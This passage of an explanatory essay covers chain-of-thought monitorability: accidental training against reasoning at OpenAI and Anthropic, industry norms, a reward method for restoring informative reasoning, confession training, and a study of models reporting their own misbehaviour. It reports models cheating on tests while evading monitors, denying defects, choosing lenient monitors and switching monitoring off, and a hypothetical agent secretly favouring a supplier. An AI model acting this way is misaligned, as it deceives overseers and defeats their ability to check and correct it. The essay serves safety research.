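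The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI and writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The remaining concern is that the training suppressed rare statements about misaligned goals. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. That is only 1.5 attempts in 100,000 overall, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, possibly without any change in its monitorability score. In OpenAI's experiments, comparable amounts of grading left several properties of the reasoning intact, but rare admissions may be more sensitive. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed such statements at roughly 3%.

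Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger share of its training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

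Redwood Research suggests two checks that take little work. In the first, a person reads random samples of exactly what the grader receives. If 8% of episodes are faulty, 100 samples have a 99.98% chance of including at least one faulty episode, but if 0.01% are faulty, the chance is only about 1%. In the second, software changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and tests whether the score changes. This check can run on many more attempts, so it is better suited to rare faults. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work and that setting up a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

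Avoiding these accidents may not be enough. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because they don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output, so training on outputs also shapes the reasoning. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on uninformative reasoning even if nobody grades the reasoning again.

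### The Frontier Model Forum's norms

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded, published an issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability. It recommends four norms:

1. Develop monitorability tests and publish the results.
2. All else equal, don't train reasoning to "look nice".
3. All else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long series of steps, until interpretability offers similar insight.
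4. Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

To illustrate the fourth norm, the Forum describes a developer that turns down a change that would slightly increase capability but make the reasoning much less legible. The Forum doesn't say what the developer should do if the gain in capability is large. The brief also allows other considerations to override its advice. For example, research might show that grading each step of the reasoning is the right approach even if monitorability suffers. A developer could therefore follow the norms in good faith and still release a model that is much harder to monitor.

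The first norm is the easiest for outsiders to verify. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite and code for calculating g-mean². They also added a filter to remove intervention questions where random variation obscures the effect of the hint, which may help with the unusable questions that critics found. Publishing the tests lets other researchers repeat them, but the questions may end up in the training data of later models.

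### Training for informative reasoning

Keeping detectors out of training doesn't restore evidence that a model has already stopped writing down. Bakker and Anwar developed a method for restoring it. They reward the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, the quantity that Anwar and colleagues had tracked during training. For each prompt, the model makes *n* attempts, each with its own reasoning and output. The reward for attempt *i* is

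$$r_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\,\ln\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+p_{i2}+\cdots+p_{in})/n}$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives output *i* after the prompt and the reasoning from attempt *k*, and $L_i$ is the length of output *i* in tokens. The formula compares how likely the output was after its own reasoning with how likely it was, on average, after the reasoning from all *n* attempts.

Suppose the purchasing agent makes four attempts at the carton order, each payment is a single token, and one attempt ends in a payment to S. The reasoning in that attempt and one other made the payment to S 90% likely, while the reasoning in the other two made it 10% likely. The average is 50%, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four attempts contained the same bland remarks about comparing quotes carefully, and each made the payment to S 50% likely, the reward would be zero.

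The method needs no monitor, because the model supplies every probability. It also needs no labeled deviations, so it could in principle preserve evidence of problems that nobody has thought to look for. In earlier work, rewarding a monitor's accuracy directly brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

Bakker and Anwar added two refinements. They cap the rewards within each group of attempts, usually at the 75th percentile, so training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. They also penalise changes in what a given piece of reasoning leads to. Without this penalty, the agent could invent a private code, for example by writing "R is cheapest" whenever it was about to pay S. The penalty uses the χ² divergence:

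$$\chi^2(P,Q)=\sum_o \frac{\bigl(P(o)-Q(o)\bigr)^2}{Q(o)}$$

*Q* is the original model's probability for each output after a piece of reasoning, and *P* is the trained model's. If the original model paid R 95% of the time after writing "R is cheapest", and the trained model pays S 95% of the time after writing the same thing, the divergence is about 17. The main experiments capped the divergence at values between 0.4 and 1.

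The penalty leaves the agent free to write different reasoning. The agent might admit that it prefers S and pay S anyway, which would make it easier to monitor. The researchers call this revelation. Or it might write a fair comparison and pay R, which they call replacement. The reward doesn't favour either outcome.

They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons.

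| | Shortened reasoning | Training against a monitor | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Source of the damage | 200 training steps with a penalty for long responses | Rewards for passing visible programming tests while evading a monitor | Synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects, then described a monitor and a threat of shutdown |
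| Misbehaviour before and after repair | Not measured | Cheated on 86.3% of programs, then 26.6% | Denied 55.6% of defects, then 24.5% |
| Monitorability before and after repair | Recovered 56% of the loss on science questions, and 42% and 24% on two other sets | Monitor caught 1.4% of cheating, then 37.4% | Monitor caught 39.5% of denials, then 93.1% |

The two kinds of improvement need separate figures, as the programming model's results show. The share of the model's programs that cheated without raising an alarm fell from about 85% before the repair to about 17% afterwards. Most of that improvement came from less cheating, because the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the cheating that remained. The monitor's false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. In the customer-support tests, the share of defects that the model denied without raising an alarm fell from about 34% to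 under 2%.

The first model had lost little before the repair, with its score falling from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale that ends at 4. The repair preserved about 80% of the savings from shorter reasoning on science questions. The paper's claim that the method recovers "most or all of the lost monitorability" is therefore generous, and fits the customer-support model better than the other two.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the results on the programming task. When the researchers simply rewarded length until the reasoning was about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. Models copying their answers into the reasoning doesn't explain the results either, since deleting the copies hardly affected monitorability. The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy in predicting whether the model's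 response would be safe rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, and an activation probe's rose by 3 to 9.

One objection is that this training also puts pressure on the reasoning text. It conflicts with the Forum's advice to train reasoning only to produce better outputs and actions, and a model might learn to write informative reasoning by default while keeping the ability to hide things. Bakker and Anwar answer that the reward doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade, and that the penalty discourages private codes. In their tests on science questions, the training did not meaningfully increase the model's control over its reasoning once they allowed for length. They acknowledge that none of this is a guarantee, and they don't yet know whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

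The answer addresses evasion better than motive. If the agent writes that S's cartons are sturdier and then pays S, it earns the reward because its reasoning predicts the payment, even if it invented the reason. An agent that always pays S still earns almost no reward, whatever it writes. The researchers also haven't extended the method yet to agents that work over many steps, where comparing alternative attempts takes much more computation.

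### Training the agent to report on itself

In December 2025, OpenAI tried a more direct approach, in which a model finishes a task and then writes a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions. The report is rewarded only for honesty, and admitting a shortcut doesn't lower the reward for the task. When GPT-5 Thinking was trained this way, it often confessed to misbehaviour that its main answer had left out. Its confessions became modestly more honest as training went on.

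The incentive to confess depends on how well the grader can recognise a lie. Suppose a report earns 1 point if the grader believes it, and the grader believes 95% of true confessions. Confessing earns 0.95 on average. If the grader detects a false denial with probability *q*, denying earns 1 − *q* on average, so confessing scores higher only if *q* is above 5%. On the carton order, a price check would easily expose a false denial. If the agent instead rejected R's cartons by claiming a quality problem that didn't exist, the grader might detect the lie only 2% of the time, and denying would score higher.

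Confession training is therefore weakest where the other records reveal least, unless honesty in cases the grader can check carries over to cases it can't. Researchers differ on how far to expect this carryover. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, cite work by Lee and colleagues in which agents learned to report their own scheming through a special tool, which reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. But Golchin and Wetter argue that teaching a model to use such a tool doesn't directly make it willing to do so. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had raised a related concern, that a model might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training.

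Golchin and Wetter tested whether four open models were willing to report their own misbehaviour. They gave each model 150 tasks designed to tempt it into misbehaving, such as a mathematics problem with a leaked answer. The model could call a tool to open a channel to an AI or human monitor, and had to describe its misbehaviour on a form. GPT-5 then read each session and decided whether the model had anything to report.

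When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it. When they had to call at least one of the tools, the rate rose to 87%. When their evaluation depended on a tool call, it reached 147%, meaning they filed more reports than there were cases. The increase came entirely from low-severity cases. Golchin and Wetter state that models never reported severe misbehaviour, but they also describe a severe case that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported as minor. The finding may therefore partly reflect how the models graded themselves.

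The models also preferred lenient monitors. Given a choice between an AI monitor and junior, senior and lead human reviewers, they sent nearly all reports to the AI or the junior reviewer. Some models also switched monitoring off. In a test that rewarded tool use and made the first two calls fail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did this in 47% of runs with two monitors, while Kimi K2.6 did so in at most 3%. However, switching monitoring off also counted as tool use, so it may just have been an easy way to earn the reward.

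Golchin and Wetter attribute the low reporting rates to unwillingness, since these models use tools well. The models may instead have often failed to notice what they had done. An agent swayed by S's name may have no record of that influence to report. The study also didn't train the models to self-report, so its results are a baseline and don't show what such training could achieve.

An agent that pursues an aim of its own has a further reason to stay silent, because a report would lead the firm to correct it. Self-reports will therefore probably reveal careless shortcuts more often than a deliberate effort to steer orders to S. The purchasing firm can still make silence harder by having software request a report after every order and send it to a recipient the agent can't choose. But if the firm replaces every agent that confesses, or the developer keeps the version that confesses least,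 they will be selecting for agents that say nothing.

### Letting outsiders check

A firm that rents its agent usually can't see how the developer graded the model or chose among versions. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks developers to disclose more in three areas:

- **Architecture.** Developers would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models. An outside evaluator could verify the figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the design.
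- **Monitorability.** Developers would publish their evidence, for example every six months. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own experiments.
- **Policy.** Developers would explain which architectures could allow much more hidden reasoning, what evidence would show that such a design was still monitorable, and how they weigh monitorability against performance.

The proposal covers any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that only employees use. Including prototypes matters because a company can abandon a design more cheaply before it has built products around it. Redwood Research also wants stress tests in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Testers would first simply tell the model to evade the monitor, then improve the prompt, and then train the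 model to evade it. If a model fails to evade the monitor in the first test but succeeds after training, this shows that it can hide its reasoning, but not that it tends to.

Constantin explains that developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as OpenAI has, must send a report to the EU's AI Office by the time a model reaches the market. The report covers evaluations, safety measures and reports from external evaluators, and includes five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Five samples could easily miss a rare problem. If 1% of runs contained a deviation, five samples would have about a 5% chance of including one. Constantin also points out that once a model stops reasoning in text, only its inputs and outputs remain, so the samples may not show what has been lost from the reasoning.

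O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that making them more capable must not make them harder for people to scrutinise. If R accused the purchasing firm of rigging its orders, a court might want to know why the agent kept rejecting R. Without readable reasoning, the court would have to infer the answer from the agent's choices alone. Existing laws may not ensure that even available evidence is kept. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep.

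Disclosure and readable reasoning both have drawbacks. Redwood Research concedes that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property. Competitors can also train their models on another company's reasoning text, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats this copying as a safety problem, particularly in cybersecurity. The Forum doesn't recommend publishing raw reasoning, since developers might then sanitise it. Confidential inspection avoids many of these problems. In November 2026 OpenAI began giving four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a secure place to work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Because OpenAI hosts the assessors, their independence depends partly on how those rules work in practice.

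Monitoring also uses computing power that could serve customers or train new models. Constantin reports that OpenAI has put the compute used to monitor its own systems at 20%. A developer that rejects a faster architecture, or delays a release until outsiders have reviewed it, may lose customers to a rival that does neither. A developer that values monitorability therefore has a reason to prefer rules that also bind its competitors.
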